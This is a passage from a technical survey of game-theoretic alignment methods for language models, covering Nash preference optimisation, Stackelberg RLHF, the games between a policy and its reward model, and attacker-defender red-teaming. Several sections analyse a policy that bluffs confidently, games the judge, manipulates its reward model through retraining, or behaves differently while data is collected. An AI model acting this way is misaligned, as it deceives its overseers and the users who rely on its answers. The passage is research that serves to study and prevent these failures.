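| INPO | Penalised | Current policy | $1/T$ | Bounded log-ratios to the reference policy |
| INPO, later proof | Penalised | Current policy | Geometric | Small constant steps |
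| Extragradient (EGPO) | Penalised | Current policy | Geometric | Suitable step size |
| Magnetic, fixed magnet | Penalised | Current policy | Geometric | $\eta \le \tau/L^2$ |
| Magnetic, moving magnet | Without penalty | Current policy | None given | Each penalised game nearly solved |

The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the preference model is reliable. Wang and colleagues move the magnet because they regard the penalised equilibrium as a distortion of people's true preferences, but moving it gives up that protection.

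The practical version of magnetic preference optimisation also changes the algorithm in a way that matters for convergence. It freezes the opponent as well as the magnet and replaces both with the current policy at fixed intervals. Between replacements, the policy maximises its win rate against a frozen opponent, minus a penalty for moving away from that same opponent. If it finished the job, the result would be

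$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi_{\mathrm{old}})/\tau\big)$$

This is ordinary self-play with a step size of $1/\tau$, and it can spiral outwards when preferences are cyclic, so the last-iterate guarantee doesn't cover it.

Wang and colleagues tested this version on safety with Gemma 2B, a small Google model. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in 51.8% of cases after one round and 79.5% after three. A version without self-play, trained on the same number of prompts, won only 30.1% and tied 54.2%. Updating the opponent clearly helped, but some of the benefit may come from moving the magnet, which lets the policy get further from the starting model. A version with a fixed magnet also did noticeably worse. Four rounds raised Llama 3 8B's average score on six general tests only from 33.2 to 34.0.

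### Finding responses that self-play never tries

In practice, a method learns about the game only from the responses it compares, and self-play compares only what the policy already produces. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that INPO can fail for this reason. With $n$ response pairs per round, there is a game in which the policy stays far from equilibrium for all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

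$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\, e^{1/(4\tau)}$$

For $\tau = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, that allows about 1.8 billion pairs without real progress. This can happen when the penalty is small because the equilibrium can depend on a response that the reference policy almost never gives.

The proposed remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a second policy to find informative responses. After each round, ENPO picks the explorer that would best expose disagreements between the current policy and alternatives consistent with the existing data. It then pairs the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. Another term keeps each new policy close to the previous one. ENPO's total regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, with no exponential dependence on $1/\tau$. But the number of comparisons in round $t$ grows as $t^3$, reaching about a million in round 100, so the experiments use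 a less demanding approximation called DENPO.

Starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, DENPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 58.3% with GPT-4o mini as the judge, compared with 53.7% for INPO and 34.8% for the starting model. The DENPO and INPO figures are averages of three training runs at each method's best setting out of four. At the step size where INPO did best, DENPO scored slightly lower, at 52.0%. DENPO scored higher than INPO with larger steps, up to eight times that size, where INPO fell below the starting model. This suggests that stability accounts for much of the gain, but DENPO also adds exploration, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. The labels came from a reward model, so they contained no cyclic preferences here either.

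The exponential bound describes a worst case. INPO gained 19 points in three rounds with $\tau = 0.0025$, although the bound would allow more than $10^{41}$ pairs without progress at that value.

### Solving the game after training

Retraining may be too expensive, or impossible for someone who can use a model only through its developer's interface. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the model unchanged and solve a small game for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash method works as follows:

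1. The model writes $N$ responses.
2. A preference model compares every pair, which fills in an $N \times N$ payoff table.
3. A linear program finds the table's equilibrium, and the method draws its answer from that mixture.

A faster version, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic self-play and averages the strategies. Averaging is practical here because each strategy is a list of $N$ probabilities.

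The theory bounds the exploitability of the result by $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error and $C$ is the inverse of the smallest probability that the language model gives to any possible response. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is weak for language models because their rarest responses have tiny probabilities, which make $C$ very large. Even with only 100 equally likely responses and an error of 0.001, the guarantee would require about 3,000 samples and would still allow a rival to win 65% of comparisons.

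The measured results are much better than the bound suggests. With 64 samples from a version of Llama 3 8B, Best-of-Nash raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on HelpSteer2, and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. On the summaries, it matched a DPO-trained version of the same model. Each test used only 100 prompts, so the margin of error is up to about 10 points. The figures also compare the best of 64 answers with a single answer. Whenever one response beats the other 63, Best-of-Nash returns it, and a knockout tournament would find the same response with 63 comparisons instead of 2,016.

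### More than two players

Wu and colleagues extend the game to $n$ policies, each of which tries to beat all the others on average. If the players share one preference model and start from the same policy, they stay identical and the exact update is the same as with two players, so the extra players matter only when they differ. One practical variant uses several past versions of the policy as opponents, which makes training smoother. Another gives each player its own reward model, so the payoffs no longer add up to a constant and the convergence guarantee is lost. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the variant with past opponents scored 57.3%, compared with 56.1% for INPO. Losing the guarantee did no visible harm to the variants with different reward models, which scored between 56.0% and 59.6%.

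### An independent test of DNO

A method's developers usually run its experiments, so a re-implementation by others is valuable. Tsai and colleagues at the software company Synopsys rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its published description. They published the results in 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, using models from that time.

Training took three rounds, each on a different third of about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the current model wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. A response rated 5 or higher counted as the winner against any response rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model had beaten GPT-4o. Length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

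| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 7.1% |

The improvement is large for both models. But offline DPO trained on an existing dataset of responses from 17 mostly older models, so DNO had fresher samples and a better teacher as well as a different procedure. The ablations, all on Llama, help to separate these:

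| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% |
| One response of its own per prompt | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| No GPT-4o responses | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o's response always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's response wins | 38.0% | 38.6% |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% |

The version with only one response from the model being trained compares that response with GPT-4o's in every training pair, so it never compares two of the model's own responses. It did as well as the full procedure with about a tenth as many pairs. The version without GPT-4o's responses, which is the closest to pure self-play, did about as well as offline DPO. On the length-controlled measure, a stronger model's answers therefore seem to have mattered more than self-play.

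The raw win rates don't show this pattern. They differ by at most 3.4 points, and each has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so most of the apparent effect of each component depends on the adjustment for length. Nobody has validated that adjustment for responses as long as the full procedure's, which averaged 5,324 characters in the ablation. In the main runs, Mistral's responses grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506.

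Changing the number of sampled responses from 1 to 7 moved the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.1 points, and changing the minimum rating gap from 1 to 5 moved it by at most 2.4. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences of this size may be noise.

GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater, the opponent and the final judge, so the student model may partly have learned to write in a style that GPT-4o rates highly. When larger models from the student's own family did the rating instead, Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral kept 82%. GPT-4o was still the final judge in those runs, and nobody recorded which model wrote the sixth response.

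The Nash guarantee doesn't apply to the practical method. The theorem covers a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, while a developer keeps only the last one. It also requires win rates against the current policy, while the training pairs include GPT-4o's responses and pairs left over from earlier rounds. The DPO loss doesn't account for the size of each difference in win rate. Most fundamentally, GPT-4o gives each response a single score, so the preferences the method learns from a batch can't contain the cycles that motivated the game.

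### Letting one policy answer second

If self-play adds little when people's preferences are close to a ranking, a different game may be more useful. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, have a leader write a response and a follower write another after reading it. Leaving out the KL penalties, the game is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

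In a standard Stackelberg game, the follower knows only the leader's strategy, but here it sees the leader's actual response. The leader therefore gains nothing by randomising, and its best choice is the response whose worst defeat by any other response is smallest.

In the three-group example from Munos and colleagues with $\epsilon = 0.06$, $y_1$ wins 36% of comparisons with its strongest rival, while $y_2$ and $y_3$ each win 32% against theirs. The leader therefore always gives $y_1$, and the follower replies with $y_2$. The Nash policy would instead mix all three responses.

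The follower is useful when someone asks for another answer. In the Condorcet paradox with three equal groups, three draws from the Nash policy include a given person's favourite 70% of the time. If the follower keeps replying to the previous response, it goes around the cycle, so three answers always include the favourite.

Pásztor and colleagues trained both roles in a single 0.5-billion-parameter model, with a prompt that tells the follower to improve the previous answer. The theoretical algorithm updates the follower faster than the leader, so that the leader faces a follower that has nearly adapted to it. A preference model gave these average win rates:

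| | Against standard RLHF | Against Nash-MD-PG | Against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 61.3% | 50.3% | |
| Follower | 65.6% | 59.4% | 60.5% |

The leader and the Nash policy tied, so changing the type of equilibrium made no difference to the first answer. The follower beat both baselines, but it had an extra answer to work from and required twice as much generation. Its lead seems to come from training the model to revise rather than from the second attempt alone, because when the Nash-MD-PG model revised its own answers with the same prompt, the revisions won only 49.3% of the time. A developer could train a model to revise without solving a game.

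The benefit was less consistent in a larger experiment that started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On AlpacaEval, which uses a judge to compare responses, the starting model scored 8.8%, the leader 35.0% and the follower's revisions 44.6%. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, the starting model scored 67.5% and the leader 71.7%, but the follower's revisions scored only 61.9%.

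### How reliable the AI judges are

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model's ratings of another model's answers, and scores can vary widely with the judge. On AlpacaEval, Mixtral 8x22B scores 30.9% in Zhang and colleagues' results, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and 9.6% in Wu and colleagues' results, with GPT-5 mini. The gap between DENPO and INPO shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.1 when GPT-4 Turbo replaces GPT-4o mini as the judge. Win rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a lead of a few points may disappear with a different judge.

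A judge also favours models trained on data it produced. Tsai and colleagues cite measurements of this "preference leakage", which averaged about 24% when the same model produced the training data and judged the results, as in their own main runs. It was between 3% and 9% when the two models were different but belonged to the same family. Bias towards the response in a particular position is easier to control. Hosseini and colleagues had their judge compare each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts agreed.

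Tsai and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a "model" answered every question with the same text, crafted to manipulate the judge, and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. None of the methods here produced anything like that text. But they all train a policy to win comparisons, often with a similar model as the judge, so some of their gains could come from exploiting weaknesses in the judge that people don't share.

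## The policy and the reward model as the two players

The preference game assumes that the judge stays the same while the policy learns. In iterative RLHF, developers keep retraining the reward model on people's judgements of the policy's latest responses, to correct errors that the policy has started to exploit. But this lets the policy influence its own future rewards, because it produces the responses that the reward model learns from. The two learners' objectives partly overlap, so this is a general-sum game, and they can settle at an equilibrium where the responses are poor.

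### Two objectives that don't add up to a constant

Gauthier and colleagues start with a simplified version in which people rate single responses. Let $\theta$ be the policy's weights, $\phi$ the reward model's weights and $U(x,y)$ the true value of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The policy maximises the usual RLHF objective,

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

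while the reward model minimises its prediction error on the policy's responses:

$$L(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\tfrac12\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward model's payoff is $-L$. Suppose that every response is worth 1 and that the policy equals the reference policy, so the penalty is zero. If the reward model scores every response 0, the policy's payoff is 0 and the reward model's is −0.5. If the scores rise to 1, the payoffs become 1 and 0, so both players gain. If the scores rise further to 2, the payoffs become 2 and −0.5, so the policy gains and the reward model loses. The payoffs sum to −0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three cases, so the game is not constant-sum.

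In ordinary training, each learner follows the slope of its own objective and treats the other's weights as fixed. If both stop at $(\theta^*,\phi^*)$, away from any limits on the weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta^*,\phi^*) = 0, \qquad \nabla_\phi L(\theta^*,\phi^*) = 0$$

These are the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium. They are sufficient if the policy is a table of probabilities and the reward model is linear in its weights, because $J$ is then concave in the probabilities and $L$ is convex in $\phi$. Neither property generally holds for neural networks, so training may stop at a point that is not an equilibrium.

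### How a policy can get stuck

An invented example shows how this equilibrium can be bad. A policy can correctly answer 60% of questions. A confident answer is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a hedged answer, which admits uncertainty, is worth 0.5. The reward model can detect only the tone of an answer, so it learns one score for confident answers and another for hedged ones. The example ignores the KL penalty and assumes that the policy sometimes hedges, so that the reward model learns the correct score of 0.5 for hedging.

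Suppose the policy at first answers confidently only when it knows the answer. Its responses are worth 0.8 on average, and the reward model gives confident answers a score of 1 and unconfident ones 0.5. The policy can then score higher by bluffing, that is, by sounding confident even when it doesn't know the answer. If it always does this, the average true value of its responses falls to 0.6. Retraining the reward model lowers the score for confident answers to 0.6, but that is still above 0.5, so the policy keeps bluffing. This is the game's only equilibrium, because the score for confident answers never falls below 0.6, however often the policy bluffs.

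A policy chosen to maximize its reward after the retraining would not bluff. If it bluffs on a share $q$ of the questions it can't answer, its average reward after retraining is $0.8 - 0.2q$, which is highest at $q = 0$.

### The part of the gradient that ordinary training drops

Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's best fit to the responses of policy $\theta$. A policy that anticipates the refit maximises $F(\theta) = J(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$, which makes it the leader in a Stackelberg game. By the chain rule,

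$$\nabla F = \nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the parameter-steering gradient, because it measures how the policy changes its own reward by changing the next reward model. LOLA uses a similar term but computes it only one training step ahead. In the response-length example, the first term after a refit is $1-2t$ and the second is $-t$, so the anticipating policy stops at a third instead of a half.

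To see which responses the second term favours, they use the influence function, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model changes when one example gets slightly more weight:

$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi \ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on that example, and $-\nabla_\phi \ell$ is the direction in which training on it moves the weights. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$ and measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain the weights.

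Let $g$ be the average of $\nabla_\phi r_\phi$ over the policy's responses, which is the direction in weight space that raises the policy's average reward fastest. An anticipating policy then acts as if each response earned an effective reward of

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + g^\top \mathcal{I}(x,y)$$

In the confidence example, let $c$ be the score for confident answers and $p$ the share of answers that are confident. Giving a confident wrong answer a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ lowers $c$ by about $\varepsilon c/p$. The lower score applies to a share $p$ of all answers, so the average reward falls by about $\varepsilon c$. The steering term is therefore $-c$, and the effective reward of a confident wrong answer is $c - c = 0$, its true value. The same calculation gives a confident right answer an effective reward of 1.

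This works for many other reward models too. With squared error, the effective reward is

$$\tilde r = r + a\,(U - r), \qquad a(x,y) = g^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi r(x,y)$$

If the reward model adds an adjustable constant to every score and fits the policy's current responses by least squares, without regularisation, then $a = 1$ for every response and the effective reward is the true value. This is because such a fit has an average error of zero, so the policy's average reward after the refit equals the average true value of its responses. The policy can therefore raise its average reward after the refit only by raising that average true value.

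Without the steering term, a policy can exploit the reward model's blind spots, and the resulting bad responses can then become training data for the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure alignment collapse. They also describe a version that never settles, in which the policy is already exploiting a new blind spot by the time retraining corrects the last one.

### Collapse in controlled experiments

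They prove that collapse can happen with a linear reward model. The policy chooses a vector $y$, whose value peaks at a target and falls off in every direction. The reward model scores it as $w \cdot y$, which always favours going further in the same direction. A cost of $\beta\|y\|^2/2$ stands in for the KL penalty, so the policy's best response is $y = w/\beta$. The reward model stops changing when $w \cdot y = U(y)$, apart from the effect of weight decay, so the two settle where

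$$\beta\,\|y\|^2 = U(y)$$

Under the theorem's conditions, this point lies beyond the best point in that direction. The peak value in the experiment is 10. With the same constants and no weight decay, a reward model that initially points straight at the target leads the policy 44% too far, to a value of about 5. A policy that anticipated the refit would stop just short of the target, at a value of 9.96.

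The experiment used vectors with 50 components, only three of which people cared about. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy increasingly used the other 47 to earn reward, and the true value of its choices fell. A policy with a correction for steering ended close to the target.

A second experiment ran for 4,000 rounds and used a small neural network, with two layers of 32 units, as the reward model. The reward model trained on only the 50 most recent responses. The ordinary policy moved towards the target at first and then drifted away, while the corrected policy again ended close to it. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds confirmed the difference.

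Two changes largely prevented collapse without any correction. One was enlarging the reward model's layers to 256 units. If a reward model can represent the true value exactly, its best fit is the same whichever responses the policy produces. The other was keeping every past response in the training data. Keeping the last 500 instead of the last 50 did not reliably help. Developers may therefore be able to avoid much of the problem by using a more capable reward model and keeping all past data.

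The corrected policies in these experiments also had an unrealistic advantage, because the correction used the true value $U$. A policy with access to $U$ could simply maximise it. The experiments support the diagnosis that ordinary training lacks the steering term, but they don't show that developers could supply that term without knowing $U$.

### The proposed correction

Gauthier and colleagues call their correction foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). It adds the steering term to the policy's objective, multiplied by an adjustable weight. Inverting $H$ is impractical for a large network, so the practical version replaces $H$ with the identity matrix. It also considers a response's effect on its own score instead of on the average score, and uses the reward model's current weights instead of the refitted ones. The correction then becomes

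$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

This penalises responses that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates. A "lookahead" version doesn't need $U$ because it uses the change in a response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered the score, the reward model was probably overrating the response and may still be doing so.

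The derivation assumes that $L$ is strongly convex, so that the reward model has a single best fit. In the neural-network experiment, this assumption failed at all 81 points checked. Replacing $H$ still made little difference to the direction of the correction. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.956, where 1 means the same direction.

They also tested FPO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short responses to a prompt. Ordinary training picked the response with the highest reward, while FPO added its correction before picking. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen response, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from a frozen model. Afterwards, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA:

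| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

In the first result, the "true preferences" came from a frozen copy of the starting model, which scored each response by its own probability of generating it. This makes the result less impressive than it looks, because the correction may mainly have kept the policy close to where it started, and the published comparisons don't include the starting model. Some of the wins may also reflect caution. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the corrected model declined to answer, while the ordinary model correctly said that none do.

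Lookahead FPO is the version that developers could use, but the evidence for it is weak. Its win rate is 52.5%, counting ties as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method also had only one training run. But the lookahead estimate was correct about 93% of the time on whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a response, so the approximation itself seems sound in this setting.

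### Rival choices of leader

In 2024, Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues introduced STA-RLHF, a game with the policy as leader and the reward model as follower. Their algorithm nests one optimisation inside the other. Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a heuristic because it doesn't derive the steering term explicitly. A later method, SPAC, keeps the same leader but updates both players on a single timescale. Cai and colleagues consider this more practical for offline training on sparse preference data.

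The argument for STA-RLHF's approach over a Nash equilibrium is that play is sequential when a separate reward model retrains on the policy's outputs, because the reward model updates in response to the policy. This argument doesn't apply to the methods of Munos and colleagues or Swamy and colleagues, in which both players are policies and the judge is fixed. As Pásztor and colleagues point out, STA-RLHF still relies on a reward model, so unlike those methods it can't represent cyclic preferences.

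Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024) instead make the reward model the leader. In *PARL*, they choose the reward in an outer optimisation and train the policy on that reward in an inner one. This requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which are impractical to compute for a large language model.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids those derivatives by using the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. The leader supplies the reward model and may exaggerate people's preferences to overcome a bias in the starting model. In the paper's example, the starting model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With $\beta = 1$, using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral answers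 to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise the share to 69%, for an average value of 1.69.

If rewards must lie between 0 and $B$, the leader's best choice is to give $B$ to every response that is better than the resulting policy's average and 0 to every response that is worse. The reason is that if $\bar U$ is the policy's average value, a small increase in the reward of $y$ changes that average at a rate of

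$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(U(x,y) - \bar U\big)}{\beta}$$

so raising a reward helps exactly when the response is better than average. Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold from samples and apply the method while the model generates text. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as those of each competing method more than 66% of the time, averaged over the test settings.

Unlike the reward model in iterative RLHF, this leader gives up accurate predictions to get the policy to produce valuable responses. The scheme also depends on the original estimates of value, so a bad response mistakenly scored just above the threshold gets the maximum reward.

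Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models*, return to the policy as leader but replace the reward model with an adversary. The adversary picks the distribution of preference data that is worst for the policy, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the observed data $\hat P$:

$$\max_\pi \;\min_{P:\,W(P,\hat P)\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim P}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R_\pi(y_w) - R_\pi(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

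$R_\pi$ is the reward that DPO infers from the policy, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance you would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other. The game is zero-sum because the adversary's gain is the policy's loss. Where the minimax theorem applies, the order of moves doesn't affect the payoffs.

Chu and colleagues prove that if the true distribution is within $\epsilon$ of the observed one, their policy's score is at most $2L_R\epsilon$ below the best possible, where $L_R$ limits how fast scores change with the data. But the same limit gives ordinary DPO the same guarantee. Moving from the observed data to the true data changes any policy's score by at most $L_R\epsilon$, so DPO's policy can lose at most that much and another policy can gain at most that much. They claim an advantage over DPO for shifts larger than $2\epsilon$, but their guarantee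 covers only shifts up to $\epsilon$.

The experimental evidence is stronger. The algorithm started from 2,000 labelled comparisons, about a thirtieth of the dataset, and had the policy label its own responses over three rounds. For Mistral-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 24.4%, compared with 9.0% for DPO on the 2,000 comparisons alone. Most of that gain came from the self-labelled data, since the same procedure without the adversary reached 19.8%. Strengthening the adversary by making $\epsilon$ ten times as large lowered the win rate to 19.8%.

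The three approaches differ in the follower's aim as well as in the order of moves:

| Approach | Leader | Follower | What the follower wants | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA-RLHF, Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model | Accurate predictions | No |
| Chakraborty and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | Reward model or its supplier | Policy | High reward | No |
| Chu and colleagues | Policy | Distribution of preferences | A low score for the policy | Yes |

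### Who really moves first

Gauthier and colleagues justify making the policy the leader by assuming that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates. Their experiments don't meet this assumption: the policy took 15 steps for each reward model update in the neural-network experiment, and both updated every four rounds in the Llama experiment. Standard RLHF is even further from it. The policy trains for many steps against a frozen reward model, so if the slower player leads, the reward model is the leader.

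As in the response-length example, though, a slow learner is a leader only if it takes the other's response into account, and neither learner does in ordinary iterative RLHF. Simultaneous play therefore better describes where ordinary training can stop, whichever side updates more often. A Stackelberg equilibrium describes where training could stop if developers added the missing term, so that one learner took the other's response into account.

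When developers choose the labels, the penalty and the retraining schedule, they can predict how the policy will respond. Garrido-Merchán treats RLHF in this way, with the designer as leader and the policy as follower. In this model, reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward from bad responses, is the follower's best response to a badly chosen reward.

### Anticipation can also become manipulation

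An anticipating policy did better in the confidence example because its average reward always matched its average true value after a refit. When the two averages differ, the steering term can reward a policy for misleading the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues describe the anticipating policy as self-correcting, but also note that a response earns a bonus if it pushes the reward model towards overrating the policy's responses. Both descriptions can be true because the factor $a$ in the effective reward can be positive or negative.

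Suppose a reward model scores ornate answers $w$ and plain ones $-w$. The policy can write an ornate answer with a true value of 0.5 or an awful plain one with a true value of −3. If it always writes the ornate one, the best fit is $w = 0.5$, which matches the true value. The awful answer then scores −0.5, so a policy that ignores its effect on the reward model never writes it. But training on the awful answer would lower the score for plain answers and therefore raise the score for ornate ones. Including this effect adds 2.5 to the awful answer's score, giving it an effective reward of 2, compared with 0.5 for the ornate one. A policy that writes the awful answer 15% of the time raises $w$ to 0.875 and its average reward to 0.61, while the average true value of its answers falls to about −0.03.

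An adjustable constant would remove this incentive, because the reward model could then fit both answers exactly. Reward models that learn from comparisons have no such constant, because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. If the policy's answers in this example are compared with a neutral response whose value and score are both 0, the incentive is weaker but remains. Writing the awful answer 8% of the time raises the average reward from 0.50 to 0.516, while the average true value falls from 0.50 to 0.22. The practical version of FPO for single ratings avoids the problem. It multiplies the error by $\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$, which can't be negative, so an overrated response never gets a bonus.

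A policy could also behave differently while developers are collecting data. In the confidence example, suppose they refit the reward model once and then use it unchanged for a second stage of training. A policy that anticipates this can admit uncertainty in the first stage, which keeps the score for confidence at 1, and then bluff in the second. Its average reward is 0.8 in the first stage and 1 in the second, while a policy that never bluffs averages 0.8 in both. But the true value of the bluffing policy's second-stage answers is only 0.6. Refitting the reward model on second-stage answers as well would remove the gain from waiting to bluff, provided that the policy receives its second-stage reward only after that refit.

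Even a perfect match between reward and $U$ protects people only as far as $U$ reflects what is good for them. In practice, $U$ comes from labelers' judgements. If labelers can't tell a bluff from a correct answer, they will rate both 1, and a policy that anticipates retraining will bluff as readily as one that doesn't.

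## Attacker and defender models trained against each other

A policy and its reward model have partly aligned objectives because of their roles, but developers who train an attacker model against a defender model choose the payoffs themselves. In work presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liu and colleagues designed Self-RedTeam as a zero-sum game, while Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame as a general-sum game.

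In both methods, the attacker rewrites a starting prompt to trick the defender, which then answers the rewritten version. The starting prompt may be harmful or harmless. The attacker wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Without the harmless requests, a defender could win by refusing everything.

### A theorem about safety at equilibrium

In the game behind Self-RedTeam's theorem, the defender gets −1 for an unsafe response and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker gets the negative of the defender's payoff. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium responds safely to every prompt. Suppose it responded unsafely to some prompt. The attacker could get 1, the highest possible payoff, by always sending that prompt, so at equilibrium the attacker must get 1 and the defender −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing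 every prompt, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the defender randomises, the same steps show only that its average reward is at least 0 on every prompt. Suppose the attacker's usual prompts earn the defender 0.2. On a prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender could give an excellent answer worth 1 in 80% of cases and an unsafe answer worth −1 in the other 20%. That averages 0.6, so the attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt, and the unsafe answers don't reduce the defender's reward because the prompt is never sent. *MAGIC* rules out this case with a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every response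 the defender might give is then at least as good as refusing, and therefore safe.

The theorem also depends on these assumptions:

- **Training reaches an equilibrium.** Liu and colleagues don't claim to prove this.
- **The judge is right.** "Safe" means safe according to a classifier with 7 billion parameters. The trained defenders also did better under other judges, so they haven't simply learned to fool this one.
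- **The attacker can send any prompt.** In training, it has to rewrite the prompts it gets, and a KL penalty keeps it near the starting model. A weakness that it never finds puts no pressure on the defender.
- **Refusing never scores below 0, and unsafe answers always do.**
- **The payoffs add up to zero.**
- **Each player chooses its strategy separately.**

The last three are doubtful for reasons that take longer to explain. Self-RedTeam's actual reward has two parts. The defender gains $h$ if its response is harmless and loses $h$ if it is harmful. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for the opposite:

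| Defender's response | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $h+f$ | $h-f$ |
| Safe answer | $h-f$ | $h+f$ |
| Harmful answer | $-h-f$ | $-h+f$ |

The assumption about refusals and unsafe answers therefore holds only if $h$ is larger than $f$.

Both players also get a reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets one for preserving the intent of the starting prompt. These rewards break the zero-sum structure. Liu and colleagues reinterpret them as soft constraints on the players' policies and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game, but it doesn't quite, because the proof relies on an attacker that always sends the same prompt and a defender that refuses everything. The constraints require the attacker to remain able to write harmless prompts and forbid the defender to refuse them. A repaired proof would need a defender that can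 always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is what the attacker tries to prevent.

Finally, Self-RedTeam uses one network for both roles. This saves memory, and Liu and colleagues wanted to see whether a model could find and fix its own blind spots. But training each role could undo the other's training. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports that, over 500 episodes with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the cosine similarity between the two roles' gradients averaged −0.008, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. This conflict is statistically clear but very small. Habits that carry over from one role to the other may matter more. When Llama 3.1 8B played the attacker, it refused to write the attack in 25% of sampled cases, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen models that Liu and colleagues trained.

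### Payoffs that don't reward gibberish

AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as two separate models. The defender is trained to comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. A good deflection engages with the question and offers safe related information without answering it. The attacker is trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and deflect harmless ones.

An invented example shows how this differs from a zero-sum game. Suppose a judge scores responses to a harmful request from 0 to 10:

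| Response | Defender | Attacker, if zero-sum | Attacker in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

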